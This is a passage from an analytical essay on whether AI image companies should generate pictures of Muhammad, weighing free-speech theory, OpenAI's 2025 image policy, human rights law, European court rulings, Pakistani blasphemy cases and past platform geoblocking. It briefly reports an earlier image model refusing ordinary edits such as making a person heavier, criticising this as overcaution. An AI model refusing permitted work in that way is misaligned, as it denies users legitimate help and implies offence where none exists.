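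Post begins *Religión y libertad de expresión*, a Spanish translation of his essay on the cartoons, by imagining a country whose citizens vote by computer every morning on such things as the colour of everyone's clothes and the menu for lunch. The majority always gets its way, but the state has banned newspapers, parties and any exchange of opinions. Post thinks we would call it a tyranny, although its people make all the decisions. Citizens govern themselves only if they can see the decisions as in some sense theirs, and modern democracies make this possible by letting everybody try to influence public opinion.

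Post objects to a rule that would let people say what they liked in public debate as long as they said it decently, because standards of civility always come from some particular community. When the British parliament debated blasphemy in 1930, one member pointed out that an educated man could attack Christianity in language the law allowed, while an uneducated man who said the same thing would be punished. The European Court of Human Rights has allowed states to suppress "gratuitously" offensive attacks on religion, and Post asks how a judge could identify these without adopting the views of the offended group. An image company that promised to draw only "respectful" satire would face the same question.

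This argument depends on how much a state cares about democratic legitimacy. Post acknowledges that his conclusion does not follow for a state that puts religious peace first, or for one where nearly everybody shares the same religious norms and the government does not mind losing legitimacy among the rest. A company that wants to allow the images everywhere needs a stronger premise. *A new map of censorship* (Dworkin, 1994) supplies one by defending free speech as a universal human right rather than a taste of Western intellectuals. But even democracies differ about the limits of that right. *The Freedom of Expression, The Harm of Expression, and The Danish Cartoons* (Schauer, 2006) places American practice at one end of a spectrum, so a company that exported American rules would be choosing an unusual version of the right.

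Both scholars were also writing about what governments may forbid. Dworkin thought British and American newspapers were right not to reprint the cartoons, because reprinting them would probably have led to deaths and readers could find them online. Post considered only the legal question and said that publishing might have been ethically wrong. Neither argument shows that a company must generate any image. That conclusion would also require that a few image generators now shape public debate so much that their refusals work like laws. This may become true, but at present a cartoonist refused by one company can use a different generator or draw the image by hand.

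### OpenAI's policy of March 2025

OpenAI adopted something close to this position when it added a new image generator to ChatGPT in March 2025. Joanne Jang, who led the company's work on model behaviour, wrote in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025) that employees of AI laboratories "should not be the arbiters" of what people may create. The company was moving from blanket refusals on sensitive subjects to a narrower effort to prevent real-world harm.

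Jang's colleagues tried to ask whether a picture made them uncomfortable because of their own opinions or because it was likely to cause harm. Earlier, the model had refused to make a person in a picture heavier or give them more Asian-looking eyes, which implied that there was something offensive about being heavy or Asian. A company that refuses a devotional portrait of Muhammad similarly implies that there is something offensive about the portrait a family prays in front of.

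She also objected to weighing small everyday benefits against imagined disasters, because the benefits would always lose. The safety argument for refusing pictures of Muhammad makes this kind of comparison, but people have died in riots over such pictures, so the disaster is not hypothetical.

Jang does not discuss religion, and her distinction between discomfort and harm leaves out people like the man Saba Mahmood met in Cairo, who felt wounded by the caricatures. His pain is not an OpenAI employee's private taste, and the two sides disagree about whether it counts as real-world harm. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* suggests that OpenAI also had commercial and political reasons for the change, since its competitor xAI allowed almost everything and American politicians were pressing AI companies to be less "woke". OpenAI has since named religious satire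 among the subjects its safeguards should cover.

Jang announced an opt-out list for public figures. Her team did not want to decide who was important enough to deserve protection, so anyone the models could depict would be able to decide for themselves. Muhammad, who died in 632, cannot add his name. A strict Sunni might argue that the hadith against image-making amount to his opting out, but Shi'i scholars who know those hadith still permit respectful portraits.

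Heirs can sometimes object on behalf of the dead, as Martin Luther King Jr.'s estate did in October 2025, when its complaint led OpenAI to stop its video generator Sora from depicting him. Muhammad has no estate, and a very large number of people trace their descent from him. One of them, Ali al-Sistani, would have no reason to join a request that also blocked the portraits he allows. Al-Azhar could apply, but Shi'a do not accept its authority. The OIC represents governments, including some that jail people for their religious opinions. If a single believer's request were enough, one person would decide for nearly two billion. Because the list covers a person rather than a kind of picture, any successful request would turn a policy of allowing the images into one of refusing them all.

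### An equal rule for unequal groups

Critics such as Tariq Modood reply to Rose that Muslims in Denmark are not in the queen's position. She has a palace and a secure place in the country, and a joke about her doesn't make it harder for her neighbours to find work. Rose admits that some Danish Muslims did not feel included by the cartoons. That matters because teasing includes people only if they can tell it is friendly.

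Image generators may make this worse. *Jyllands-Posten* had to ask professionals and got twelve drawings. A teenager with a generator could make a hundred in an afternoon, each with a Muslim classmate's face in it. The classmate could use the same tool to mock the teenager, but in a class of thirty with two Muslim pupils, a rule that applies equally to everyone will probably still lead to many more pictures aimed at those two.

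Dworkin replies that minorities need laws against discrimination, and that it is fair to enforce these laws against bigots only if they were free to speak before the vote. Post agrees that states should fight discrimination against Muslims and accepts that hostile speech may contribute to it. He prefers other remedies where they work, such as education about Islam, fair access to jobs and housing, and rules on speech in workplaces and schools. He also compares the Danish cartoons with what European hate speech laws usually forbid, and finds no racist epithets or calls for discrimination or violence in them.

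A ban can also burden some people more than others. Post discusses Wafa Sultan, a Syrian-American psychiatrist from a Muslim family who publicly condemned violence by Islamic extremists. Clerics called her an infidel and said she had done Islam more harm than the Danish cartoons. She also received death threats. A rule that protected Muslims from offence would stop people like her from mocking the clerics who threaten them, and they often have fewer outlets than a Danish newspaper editor.

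That is a good reason to allow satire of religion, but it doesn't lighten the two pupils' burden. A company could help them without a special rule for Muhammad by refusing pictures that degrade a private person, whatever their religion. The rule would protect the pupils from personal abuse but would not keep a caricature of the Prophet out of the class chat.

### Author or host?

A company whose models generate images cannot easily claim, as a social media company can, that it only hosts other people's pictures. Jang herself writes of people who can be "depicted by our models", which suggests that the models do the depicting.

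The company's share of the authorship depends on the request. If the Danish magazine types "a funny caricature of Muhammad", it has chosen the subject and the tone, but the system has to supply the joke. The system might draw him leading a donkey or with a bomb in his turban, and the bomb would be a comment about Muslims that nobody at the magazine had written. If a cartoonist uploads a finished sketch and asks for cleaner lines, the joke is entirely his.

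One could reply, as Miah did about Islamic law, that the user is responsible. Police sometimes take that view. NDTV's *Haryana Police Arrest 2 For Creating Violent AI Image Of Cop* (2026) reports that police in India arrested two people who had allegedly used an AI chatbot to make a misleading picture of a violent scene. But the user's guilt does not clear the company, just as a customer's guilt does not clear a painter who works on commission.

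A printing firm is perhaps a better comparison. It can credibly say that it endorses none of its jobs as long as it prints every lawful one. OpenAI, however, refuses some lawful requests. The Decoder reports that in 2025 the company blocked requests to copy a named artist's style. If a company protects a painter's style but draws the Prophet as a terrorist, Muslims can fairly ask why it made that choice.

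Treating the company as an author also means that the free speech argument protects its right to decline to draw Muhammad as much as its right to draw him. The more a picture is the company's own speech, the less a user can complain of being silenced when the company refuses to make it.

### The student in Lahore

Four of the five requests are fairly easy under this rule. The art history teacher gets her copy of the miniature without proving that she teaches. The household in Isfahan gets its portrait, if it can reach the service. The video maker gets a depiction of a Sikh Guru, although the company has not asked what Sikhs think. The Danish magazine gets its caricature and takes a risk that it understands, in a country where the law allows publication and the police will try to protect the magazine.

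Request D uses the same words and would get the same picture, but the student who sends it is in Pakistan. Section 295-C of the Pakistan Penal Code punishes anyone who defiles the name of Muhammad, directly or indirectly, and expressly includes visible representations. Barnabas Aid's *Two Christian brothers sentenced to death for “blasphemy” in Pakistan* (2018) reports that prosecutors used three blasphemy provisions against Qaiser and Amoon Ayub, two Christian brothers from Lahore, and that only Section 295-C carries the death penalty. The section covers far more than mockery. Post mentions a medical college lecturer who was sentenced to death for speculating that Muhammad's parents might not have been Muslims.

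The Ayub case concerned articles and portraits on a website, according to Gulf News' *Pakistan*. The site was registered in Qaiser's name. He says he closed it in 2009 and that Muslim friends later revived it and left his name in the copyright notice. A court sentenced Qaiser and his brother Amoon to death in 2018. Christian Heritage News' *Christian’s Death Sentence Upheld under Blasphemy Law in Pakistan* (2026) reports that on 7 October 2026 the Supreme Court upheld Qaiser's sentence and acquitted Amoon, because prosecutors had not shown that Amoon was personally involved. Amoon had spent almost 12 years in prison by then, according to IANS's *Pakistan* (2026). Spirit FM's *Pakistan's Supreme Court upholds Christian's death sentence for blasphemy* reports that Qaiser's lawyers have asked the court to review its ruling and that a European rights group wants the president to pardon him.

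Muslims face the same charge. On 20 November 2026 an anti-terrorism court in Rawalpindi sentenced Muhammad Ibtisam Mustafa to death over Facebook content about the Prophet, eight years after the case began. *Social Media Blasphemy Earns Death Sentence In Pakistan* (Zulqernain, 2026) notes that higher courts overturn many such convictions and the state has never executed anyone for blasphemy, but defendants risk being killed by vigilantes. Online cases have become common. Pakistan's National Commission for Human Rights counted 767 people in prison on blasphemy charges in mid-2024, compared with 213 in all of 2023, and CNN Indonesia's *Gelombang Kasus Penistaan Agama di Pakistan Picu Kekhawatiran HAM* (2026) describes continuing concern about whether the accused get a fair hearing.

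None of these reports says that an AI system made the pictures, but an image generator could give a prosecutor better evidence than the Ayubs' website did. The student's account may contain his name, his payment details and a request in his own words for a picture that mocks the Prophet.

A defender of the rule can say that the student is an adult who knows Pakistani law better than anyone at OpenAI. He may have good reasons to criticise a law that has put hundreds of people in prison, and a company that refuses him helps the state enforce it. The company could warn him about the danger and still draw the picture, which would keep the outcome uniform. Post's argument also has some force in Pakistan, because a blasphemy law denies Christians like the Ayubs a full part in public debate. This reply is persuasive as long as the student is the only person at risk.

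A warning to the user does not protect people who never asked for a picture, and they are often the ones endangered. Someone with a grudge could generate a caricature and send it from an account in a neighbour's name. In Turkey, police detained the social media personality Fatma Soydaş for insulting religion over images that her lawyers say somebody had altered with AI, according to Bianet's *Social media personality Fatma Soydaş detained for insulting religion over ‘AI-altered’ images* (2026). In Pakistan, an accusation can also endanger a whole neighbourhood. In August 2023, crowds in Jaranwala burned churches and dozens of Christian homes after a rumour that two Christians had desecrated the Quran.

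The Pakistani government could also block the generator altogether, as it blocked YouTube for more than three years over *Innocence of Muslims*. Rose would expect a company that gave in on Muhammad to face more demands, and he may be right. But students in Lahore also use ChatGPT for homework and job applications, and most of them will never ask it for a caricature. If the company refused to give in and the government blocked ChatGPT, they would lose that help, and the student who wanted the caricature still would not get it.

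## The case for one rule drawn from human rights law

Human rights law would let a company refuse some caricatures of Muhammad without banning all pictures of him. It protects believers from people who stir up hatred against them, but it doesn't protect their beliefs from ridicule. A company that applied this standard everywhere could still give different answers to the same request in Copenhagen and Lahore.

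### What the treaty protects

The central text is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty that more than 170 states have joined. Denmark, Pakistan, Iran and the United States are parties, while Saudi Arabia and Malaysia are not. Article 19 gives everyone the right to seek, receive and share ideas of all kinds across borders. The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the treaty, explains in *General comment No. 34* (2011) that this right extends to images and works of art, including deeply offensive ones.

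A state that wants to limit the right must meet three conditions. It must write the restriction into a law precise enough for people to know what they may do. The restriction must serve a purpose that Article 19 lists: the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or public morals. It must also be necessary and proportionate, so a state may not use it if a milder measure would work. The Committee does not let a state base a public morals restriction on the principles of a single tradition, so Al-Azhar's ruling alone would not be enough to justify banning pictures of Muhammad on those grounds.

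Article 19 permits some restrictions, but Article 20 requires states to outlaw advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. The United States, whose constitution protects much speech of this kind, joined the treaty with a reservation to Article 20. Any ban under Article 20 must also meet the three conditions in Article 19.

Under paragraph 48 of the general comment, laws against showing disrespect for a religion are incompatible with the Covenant unless they target the incitement described in Article 20. Even then, a state may not favour one religion over another or believers over non-believers, and may not punish people for criticising religious leaders or doctrine. Pakistan's Section 295-C, under which a court sentenced Qaiser Ayub to death, protects only Muhammad and does not require incitement, so it plainly conflicts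 with this paragraph. The Committee's comments carry authority but do not bind states as the treaty does. In 2024 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, reaffirmed that blasphemy laws are incompatible with human rights, according to Humanists UK's *Choose human rights, not blasphemy laws* (2024).

When the OIC gave up its campaign against "defamation of religions" in 2011, governments agreed on a text that follows the same approach. The UN Human Rights Council's *Combating intolerance, negative stereotyping and stigmatization* (2011), usually called Resolution 16/18, passed without a vote. It deals with discrimination and violence against persons, and the only speech it asks states to criminalize is incitement to imminent violence. For other kinds of intolerance, it recommends education, dialogue between faiths and public condemnation by leaders. *UN HRC Resolution 16-18*, by the free-expression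 group ARTICLE 19, says the resolution is widely regarded as a landmark of the Council's first decade. But the resolution does not define incitement, so governments with very different ideas of it could all support the text.

### Why a company would follow rules for states

No company has signed the Covenant, and a user cannot sue OpenAI under Article 19 for refusing a request. The argument for following the law anyway usually starts from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under these nonbinding principles, companies should avoid infringing people's rights and address any harm they contribute to, even where the local government does neither.

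David Kaye, then the UN's expert on freedom of expression, argued in 2018 that social media companies should base their content policies on human rights law rather than local laws or their own interests. A company with users in almost every country needs reasons it can give all of them, and its employees' taste is a poor reason. It may also need an answer for a government that demands censorship. Pakistan, for example, has ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, so a company can cite Pakistan's own commitments when it objects. The UN human rights office encourages this use of the law, and its *Threshold test on hate speech now available in 32 languages* recommends the office's test for incitement to social media companies deciding whether to restrict a post or an image.

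Following human rights law would change how image companies write their rules. OpenAI's footnote on "religious satire" would fail the law's requirement of precision, because users cannot tell from it whether a caricature of Muhammad is allowed. The company would have to publish a clearer rule, preferably with examples. It would also have to consider milder measures than refusal, such as drawing the scene without the element that makes it hateful.

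However, the comparison with states is weak in one respect, because a company cannot imprison a cartoonist whose work it refuses. Under the general comment, freedom of expression also includes the freedom not to express an opinion, so a company that counts as an author of its pictures could cite the same treaty to defend a refusal. A company that dominated the market would have a weaker defence, since the Committee asks states to prevent private media groups from becoming so dominant that they reduce the diversity of views.

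Companies also restrict more speech than a state may under human rights law. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions against that law, upheld the removal of a video showing people in blackface as the Dutch figure Zwarte Piet, although the video only showed a child's festive visit. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek has warned that human rights law is so open to interpretation that companies could use its language to justify what they wanted to do anyway.

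### Six factors and two identical requests

The best-known test for incitement is the Rabat Plan of Action, which experts adopted in Rabat in 2012 after the UN human rights office held workshops in Vienna, Nairobi, Bangkok and Santiago. The full text is in OHCHR's *Report of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2013). The experts concluded that freedom of religion does not include a right to have a religion "free from criticism or ridicule", and proposed six factors for judging whether speech is criminal. According to Faith4Rights' *One-pager on "incitement to hatred"* (2022), the speech must satisfy all six.

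Here is how the factors might apply to the two requests for the same caricature:

| Factor | C. Danish magazine | D. Student in Lahore | What an image generator can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Muslims are a minority who face some hostility | Muslims are the large majority | The user's approximate location |
| Speaker | An editor with a public platform | A private person | Only what the user reveals |
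| Intent | Probably to mock or make a political point | Unknown | Hints in the request |
| Content and form | A mocking caricature | The same caricature | The whole picture, once it exists |
| Extent | The magazine's readers, and perhaps the world | One phone, or all of Pakistan | Nothing |
| Likelihood of harm | Low in most years | Low for Muslims, high for the student | Very little |

The requirement of intent excludes many caricatures from the prohibition. The speaker must intend to promote hatred of a group in public, so recklessness or merely circulating material is not enough. A magazine that wants to make fun of Muhammad, or to prove that it can, doesn't meet this requirement unless it also wants readers to hate Muslims. Neither does a student who intends to keep the picture on his phone. Based on the information in the two requests, a company should probably draw both pictures.

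The drafters wrote the test for a judge hearing a case after publication, but an image generator must accept or refuse a request before anyone has used the picture. It can assess content quite well and intent a little, but it can't observe the extent of publication and can only guess at the likelihood of harm. A company would almost never refuse a request if it required evidence for all six factors, but if it guessed at the missing ones, it would no longer really be applying the test.

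A company could defend a lower threshold by arguing that refusing a picture is much milder than convicting someone of a crime. The Rabat Plan gives this some support. It recognises a category of lawful speech that still raises concerns about tolerance and respect, and it recommends that the media, through self-regulation, be alert to negative stereotypes of groups. A company could treat itself as part of the media and decline to draw Muslims as terrorists, but it would then be relying more on its own editorial judgement than on the law of incitement.

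The Rabat test also does not cover the main danger in Lahore. The test is about harm to the group that the speech targets, here Muslims, but the student's caricature is far more likely to lead to violence against the student or against Christians blamed for it. Human rights law treats such violence as a failure by the attackers and the state. The UN Human Rights Committee says that states must protect people from attacks meant to silence them, and that a state restricting speech because of a threat must show a direct and immediate connection between the speech and the threat. This is right in principle, but it is of little use to a Christian family in Jaranwala if the police do not come.

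Taking location into account could make the result worse. Muslims are more vulnerable in Copenhagen than in Lahore, so the test gives slightly more reason to refuse the magazine than the student, even though only the student could face a death sentence. If somebody wanted the picture to frame a Christian neighbour, this might well be incitement against Christians, but nothing in the request would show it.

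### Insulting a prophet or his followers

Jeremy Waldron, who argued against Dworkin that hate speech laws can be legitimate, gives one of the clearest accounts of the difference between people and their beliefs. In *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012), he argues that the law should protect people's standing as ordinary members of society. By this he means their assurance that they can go to work, school or the shops and be treated as equals. A book arguing that Muhammad was a fraud may hurt Muslims far more than a poster that calls them vermin, but only the poster attacks that assurance.

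On Waldron's view, the man in Cairo who told Saba Mahmood that the cartoons had wounded him suffered a real injury, but not one that the law should prevent, because his standing in Cairo was never in doubt. Mahmood could object that Waldron's distinction suits people who see their religion as separate from themselves, whereas a devout Muslim's love of the Prophet is part of who he is. But if every deeply held belief counted as part of the believer, nobody could safely criticise a religion, and people like Wafa Sultan could not say most of what they wanted to say.

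The drawing of Muhammad with a bomb in his turban is the hardest test of the distinction. Westergaard said he was attacking terrorists who find justification in Islam. On that reading, the drawing is about a religion and what some people do in its name. Tariq Modood read it as a comment on Muslims, which would make it an attack on their standing. Waldron thought the cartoons could count as a critique of Islam but would come close to a libel on Muslims if they suggested that most Muslims supported violence. He thought the Danish prosecutor was probably right not to bring charges.

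Small changes to Westergaard's drawing could make its target clear. If it showed every father at a school gate wearing the turban with the bomb, it would be about ordinary Muslims, and a company could refuse it with some confidence. If the caption named a terrorist group and quoted its leader, the target would be the group. The drawing has no such details. A company could ask a user who wanted something similar what the picture was meant to say, but the user could lie, and viewers might read the picture the other way regardless.

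A company that followed Waldron's distinction would also be more willing to allow a drawing of Muhammad naked than one of him with a bomb, which many believers would find strange. The naked caricatures that *Charlie Hebdo* printed in 2012 were cruder than Westergaard's bomb drawing, and many Muslims probably found them more humiliating to the Prophet. But a drawing of him naked implies nothing about whether his followers are dangerous.

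### How judges have disagreed

The European Court of Human Rights applies another treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights, to 46 states, including Denmark and Turkey. The court protects speech that offends or shocks, and believers must accept that others will deny their beliefs. But speakers also have a duty to avoid, as far as possible, gratuitous offence to things that people hold sacred. How strictly a state may enforce this duty depends on the *margin of appreciation*, the leeway that the court gives national authorities. In *Rabczewska v. Poland* (2022), the court said that this margin is wide on religious matters because Europe has no common view of how far to protect believers' feelings, and because local authorities know best what would disturb the religious peace.

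The court has decided similar disputes differently:

| Case | What the state punished or suppressed | Did it violate free expression? | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Otto-Preminger-Institut v. Austria* (1994) | A film mocking God, Jesus and Mary | No | 6–3 |
| *İ.A. v. Turkey* (2005) | A novel with passages about Muhammad's sex life | No | 4–3 |
| *E.S. v. Austria* (2018) | Seminars implying that Muhammad was a paedophile | No | 7–0 |
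| *Rabczewska v. Poland* (2022) | An interview mocking the Bible's authors | Yes | 6–1 |

In the first case, Austrian authorities seized a film before a cinema in Innsbruck could show it. The film presented God as senile and Christ as a cretin, according to the case summary *Otto-Preminger-Institut v Austria*. The court relied on the lack of a uniform European view of religion's place in society, as Law and Pluralism's *Otto-Preminger-Institut v. Austria* explains. The three dissenters thought the states' margin of discretion could not be wide. They also argued, in an opinion reproduced by the legal database Lexploria, that officials should not decide whether speech contributes to progress, because their own idea of progress would influence the decision.

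In *İ.A. v. Turkey*, four of the seven judges at the European Court of Human Rights accepted a publisher's conviction in Turkey over a novel because they considered some passages an abusive attack on the Prophet. The fine was very small, and Turkey had not seized the book. The other three judges thought the European Court should reconsider its approach to blasphemy.

In its 2018 *Judgment E S v Austria*, the European Court of Human Rights ruled against an Austrian woman who had given seminars on Islam. She had said that Aisha was six when Muhammad married her, and asked what to call this if not paedophilia. The court endorsed the Austrian courts' view that this was an abusive attack which could stir up prejudice and endanger religious peace. Bougiakiotis (2018), in *E.S. v Austria*, accused the court of double standards. Smet (2019), in *Free speech versus religious feelings, the sequel*,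 describes the "impassioned criticism" that followed, especially from the legal scholar Marko Milanovic, who thought the court was indirectly allowing blasphemy laws.

Four years later the court sided with Dorota Rabczewska, a Polish pop singer known as Doda. She had told an interviewer that she found science more convincing than the writings of someone drunk on wine and high on weed. Two people complained, and a Polish court fined her about 1,160 euros. The Strasbourg judges noted that she was not contributing to a serious debate, a point that had counted against the woman in Austria. But the Polish courts had not examined whether her words could stir up hatred or disturb the religious peace, and the Polish offence required only that somebody felt offended. Austrian law, by contrast, required an insult capable of arousing justified indignation, and the Austrian courts had explained the danger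 they saw.

The outcome therefore depended largely on the quality of the national court's reasoning, and Poland might have won if its judges had written a better judgment. The seven European judges applied the same Convention text but disagreed about what it meant for one sentence about the Bible. Two of those who sided with Rabczewska wanted to abandon the older cases and allow punishment only for speech that severely disturbs public order and calls for violence. The lone dissenter, Krzysztof Wojtyczek, thought her case resembled those in which the European Court had accepted restrictions.

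A company that wanted to follow human rights law would also have to choose between the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg and the UN Human Rights Committee. The Strasbourg court allows states some latitude, called the margin of appreciation, so Austria may punish the speaker and Denmark may leave her alone, and both comply. That is useful to governments, but it doesn't tell a company which rule to adopt. The UN committee rejects the margin of appreciation and assesses for itself whether a restriction was necessary. Under its approach, the Austrian conviction looks very hard to justify unless the seminars amounted to incitement.

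A Moroccan man and two Moroccan associations complained to the European Court of Human Rights about the *Jyllands-Posten* cartoons. In 2006 the court declined to hear them because they were not within Denmark's jurisdiction, so it never ruled on whether Denmark should have punished the newspaper. An AI company has customers both in the country where an image is published and in the country where it offends people, so it cannot turn away complaints for the same reason.

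### Governments fall out again

The agreement behind Resolution 16/18 lasted until 2023, when a man burned a Quran outside a Stockholm mosque. Pakistan, acting for the OIC, asked the UN Human Rights Council for an urgent debate. On 12 July the Council passed *Countering religious hatred constituting incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence* (2023) by 28 votes to 12, with seven abstentions. The resolution condemns the desecration of the Quran and says that states must prohibit the public burning of a holy book "with the intent to incite discrimination, hostility or violence". India, South Africa, Ukraine and Argentina voted in favour. France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, and Mexico and Chile were among those that abstained.

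That condition about intent is close to the wording of Article 20, so the two sides disagreed mainly about whether burning a Quran is incitement in itself. Humanists International's *UN passes contested resolution condemning "desecration of sacred books and religious symbols"* (2023) objects that the resolution equates all desecration with religious hatred, and ARTICLE 19's *UN* calls it regressive.

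After the vote, both Pakistan and the United States cited Resolution 16/18 in support of their positions, according to UNOG Newsroom's *HRC 53* (2023). Pakistan's ambassador, Khalil Hashmi, rejected the argument that human rights law protects individuals but not books, pointing out that it also protects people from the effects of climate change. His analogy has some merit, since a law can protect a thing because people suffer when someone damages it. But almost any ridicule of a religion makes some believer suffer, so this reasoning would justify many restrictions, most of which the Rabat Plan rules out. The American ambassador, Michèle Taylor, argued that restrictions would only push hateful ideas into new places and draw attention to them.

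Denmark abolished its blasphemy law in 2017 but passed a new restriction on 7 December 2023, by 94 votes to 77. The law forbids improper treatment of texts important to a recognised religious community, such as burning or tearing up a Quran, in public or with the intent to spread images of the act. The maximum penalty is two years in prison. The government mainly wanted to reduce the threat of terrorism and repair relations with Muslim countries after a series of Quran burnings. It had first proposed to protect religious objects as well, but narrowed the bill after critics called it too vague.

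The law does not forbid drawings of Muhammad, so a Danish magazine can still publish the caricature in Request C. It probably doesn't cover someone who generates a picture of a burning Quran, since no actual book is burned. But the law punishes disrespect for a religious text without requiring incitement, which is very hard to reconcile with paragraph 48. In October 2005, Denmark's prime minister told ambassadors from Muslim countries that offended people could go to court. Eighteen years later, a different Danish government concluded that public safety justified a restriction that a UN committee had advised against.

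### Clear cases and disputed ones

The standard gives clear answers to three of the five requests. The teacher's copy of a miniature, the household's devotional portrait and the respectful picture of a Sikh Guru do not advocate hatred of anyone, so a company that followed human rights law would draw all three, whatever Al-Azhar or a Sikh authority taught about images. It would also refuse a poster that showed a named mosque in flames and told people to meet there that night, in any country and whatever the user said about its purpose.

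A company that allowed all depictions under its ordinary rules would give the same answers in these cases, but the two positions differ over caricatures. A company applying human rights law could refuse to draw Muhammad with a bomb in his turban during a week of attacks on Danish mosques, especially if the user wanted a hundred copies for a march past one of them. It would probably draw the same picture for an editorial page in a year without such attacks. To distinguish these requests reliably, the company would need to know about the march.

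The standard also favours one side of the religious dispute. It does not protect people who object to every depiction of the Prophet, or those who object only to insults to him. It addresses the complaint about how Muslims are treated only where that complaint concerns hatred and its consequences. Defenders can say that the standard treats Christians and atheists the same way, and that a minority that relies on free speech to practise its religion benefits from it. That is a good argument that the rule is fair, but a believer who thinks the picture is a grave wrong has no particular reason to be satisfied.

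Two careful reviewers could apply all six Rabat factors to the caricatures in between and still disagree, as the Strasbourg judges have done with fuller evidence. A company could make its decisions more consistent by publishing examples, such as a bomb in a turban that it would draw and one that it would not. The company's own employees would have to choose those examples, which would determine the outcome of most disputed requests.

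## The case for different rules in different places

Under a human rights standard, employees of an American company would decide which borderline caricatures a user in Pakistan may have. Some people think Danes and Pakistanis should each decide this for themselves. A company that agreed would draw the mocking caricature for the Danish magazine but refuse the student in Lahore.

Following local rules can leave decisions about blasphemy to voters. Danes can replace the politicians who repealed their country's blasphemy law, and a company that refused caricatures in Copenhagen to please Pakistan's government would take that decision away from them. This democratic argument is much weaker where people cannot vote out their government, as in Saudi Arabia. Local authorities may also be better judges of what will start a riot in their city, as the European Court of Human Rights has argued.

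Platforms had a more practical reason for different rules. A company that blocks a picture only in one country can keep operating there and leave the picture up elsewhere.

### Facebook and Pakistan, 2010

In April 2010 an American television channel censored an episode of the cartoon *South Park* in which Muhammad appeared, after threats against the show's creators. Molly Norris, a cartoonist in Seattle, responded with a drawing that proposed an "Everybody Draw Mohammed Day" on 20 May. She soon disowned the idea, but a Facebook page promoting it attracted more than 115,000 followers, according to The Escapist. eWeek's *Facebook, YouTube Banned in Pakistan* (2010) reports that Facebook believed the page broke none of its terms but might be illegal in some countries.

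The Islamic Lawyers' Movement took the matter to court in Lahore. On 19 May Pakistan's telecommunications regulator blocked all of Facebook on the court's order, and it blocked YouTube a day later. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates blocked only the page, according to OpenNet Initiative's *Pakistan Lifts Facebook Ban; Bangladesh Cracks Down*.

It is unclear who removed the page. The Express Tribune's *Facebook page that stirred rage in Pakistan removed* (2010) reports that the organiser apparently took it down on 21 May and that Facebook denied taking any action, while the BBC reported that Facebook had withdrawn it. The Lahore court lifted the ban on 31 May. The next day, according to ProPakistani (2010), Facebook said it had restricted access to the content in certain countries "out of respect for local rules" but had not removed it. It had also restricted access in India about a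 week earlier.

The restriction seems to have helped Pakistanis get Facebook back, and the German broadcaster DW later described it as the reason the government lifted the ban. But VOA reports that the court insisted that "blasphemous" content stay blocked and asked the government to consider a filter like Saudi Arabia's, so a dispute about one page led to a call for wider censorship. Bangladesh blocked all of Facebook just as Pakistan was relenting, and police in Dhaka arrested a man for posting images of Muhammad. Later that year, Norris went into hiding after the preacher Anwar al-Awlaki named her as a target, a threat that blocking a page in Pakistan could not remove.

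### YouTube and *Innocence of Muslims*, 2012

Two years later an Egyptian television channel showed part of *Innocence of Muslims*, a crude American film that presents Muhammad as a thug and a child molester. Crowds attacked the American embassy in Cairo, and protests spread to other countries. Google, which owns YouTube, decided that a 14-minute trailer on the site complied with YouTube's guidelines and left it up, but restricted it in India, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, where it was illegal.

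Google also blocked the trailer in Egypt and Libya, where it had received no legal order. Pellot's *Has Innocence of Muslims ended the innocence of YouTube?* reports that Google's statement on 15 September cited "the very sensitive situations in these two countries". Global Voices, a network of bloggers, called the move unprecedented for Google. For the first day, Egyptian users saw a message incorrectly attributing the block to a legal request, which Google later called an error. The White House had asked Google to review the film, so Egyptians had some reason to wonder who had made the decision.

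Twenty countries eventually contacted Google about the film, its legal director reported in *Transparency Report* (Infantino, 2013). Seventeen wanted a local block, and three, including the United States, asked only for a review. According to Index on Censorship, Google granted eight of the requests. Google refused Pakistan, Bangladesh and Afghanistan, where YouTube had no local version, and all three governments then blocked the whole site. Users' continued access to YouTube therefore depended partly on whether Google had already built a local version for their country.

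The blocks probably did little to stop the violence. In Egypt and Libya they came after the first attacks. Pakistan's prime minister ordered YouTube blocked on 17 September, according to Los Angeles Times' *Pakistani protests against anti-Islamic film leave at least 1 dead* (2012). Four days later, on a national holiday the government had declared in the Prophet's honour, at least 19 people died in protests. PBS's *Anger Over Drone Strikes, Anti-Islam Film Provokes Deadly Protests in Pakistan* attributes the unrest to American drone strikes as well as the film. Many people objected to the trailer's existence anywhere, rather than to being able to watch it at home. Los Angeles Times' *More countries push to block YouTube over anti-Islam video* (2012) found that some critics were still dissatisfied even in countries that had blocked it. More people might have died without the blocks, but nobody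 can show this.

Pakistan restored YouTube in January 2016, after Google launched a Pakistani version. According to DW's *Pakistan lifts YouTube ban* (2016), the Pakistan Telecommunication Authority could use an online form to ask Google to block material for users in the country. Millions of people got back a site they used for lectures and music. A Pakistani critic complained on Global Voices that the arrangement disregarded three years of campaigning to replace state censorship with self-regulation.

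### Twitter's withheld posts

Until January 2012, Twitter could only remove a post for everyone. That month it introduced a tool to block individual posts in specific countries, and Twitter (2012) gave French and German bans on pro-Nazi content as examples of laws it might have to follow. The company promised to act only on a valid legal request, to put a notice where the post had been, and to send details to Chilling Effects, a public archive of takedown demands. Google's blocks in Egypt that September would not have met the first condition, because Google had not received a valid legal request.

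In May 2012 Pakistan blocked Twitter for part of a day over a contest to draw Muhammad, then restored it even though Twitter had removed nothing. In 2014 Twitter withheld everything listed in five requests from an official at the Pakistan Telecommunication Authority: crude drawings of the Prophet, photographs of burning Qurans, messages from anti-Islam bloggers, and posts by an American pornographic actress. The journalist Robert Mackey reported that some of the blocks seemed timed for that year's Everybody Draw Muhammad Day. Twitter argued that losing a few posts was better than losing the site, according to *Blasphemy and Social Media in Pakistan* (2014).

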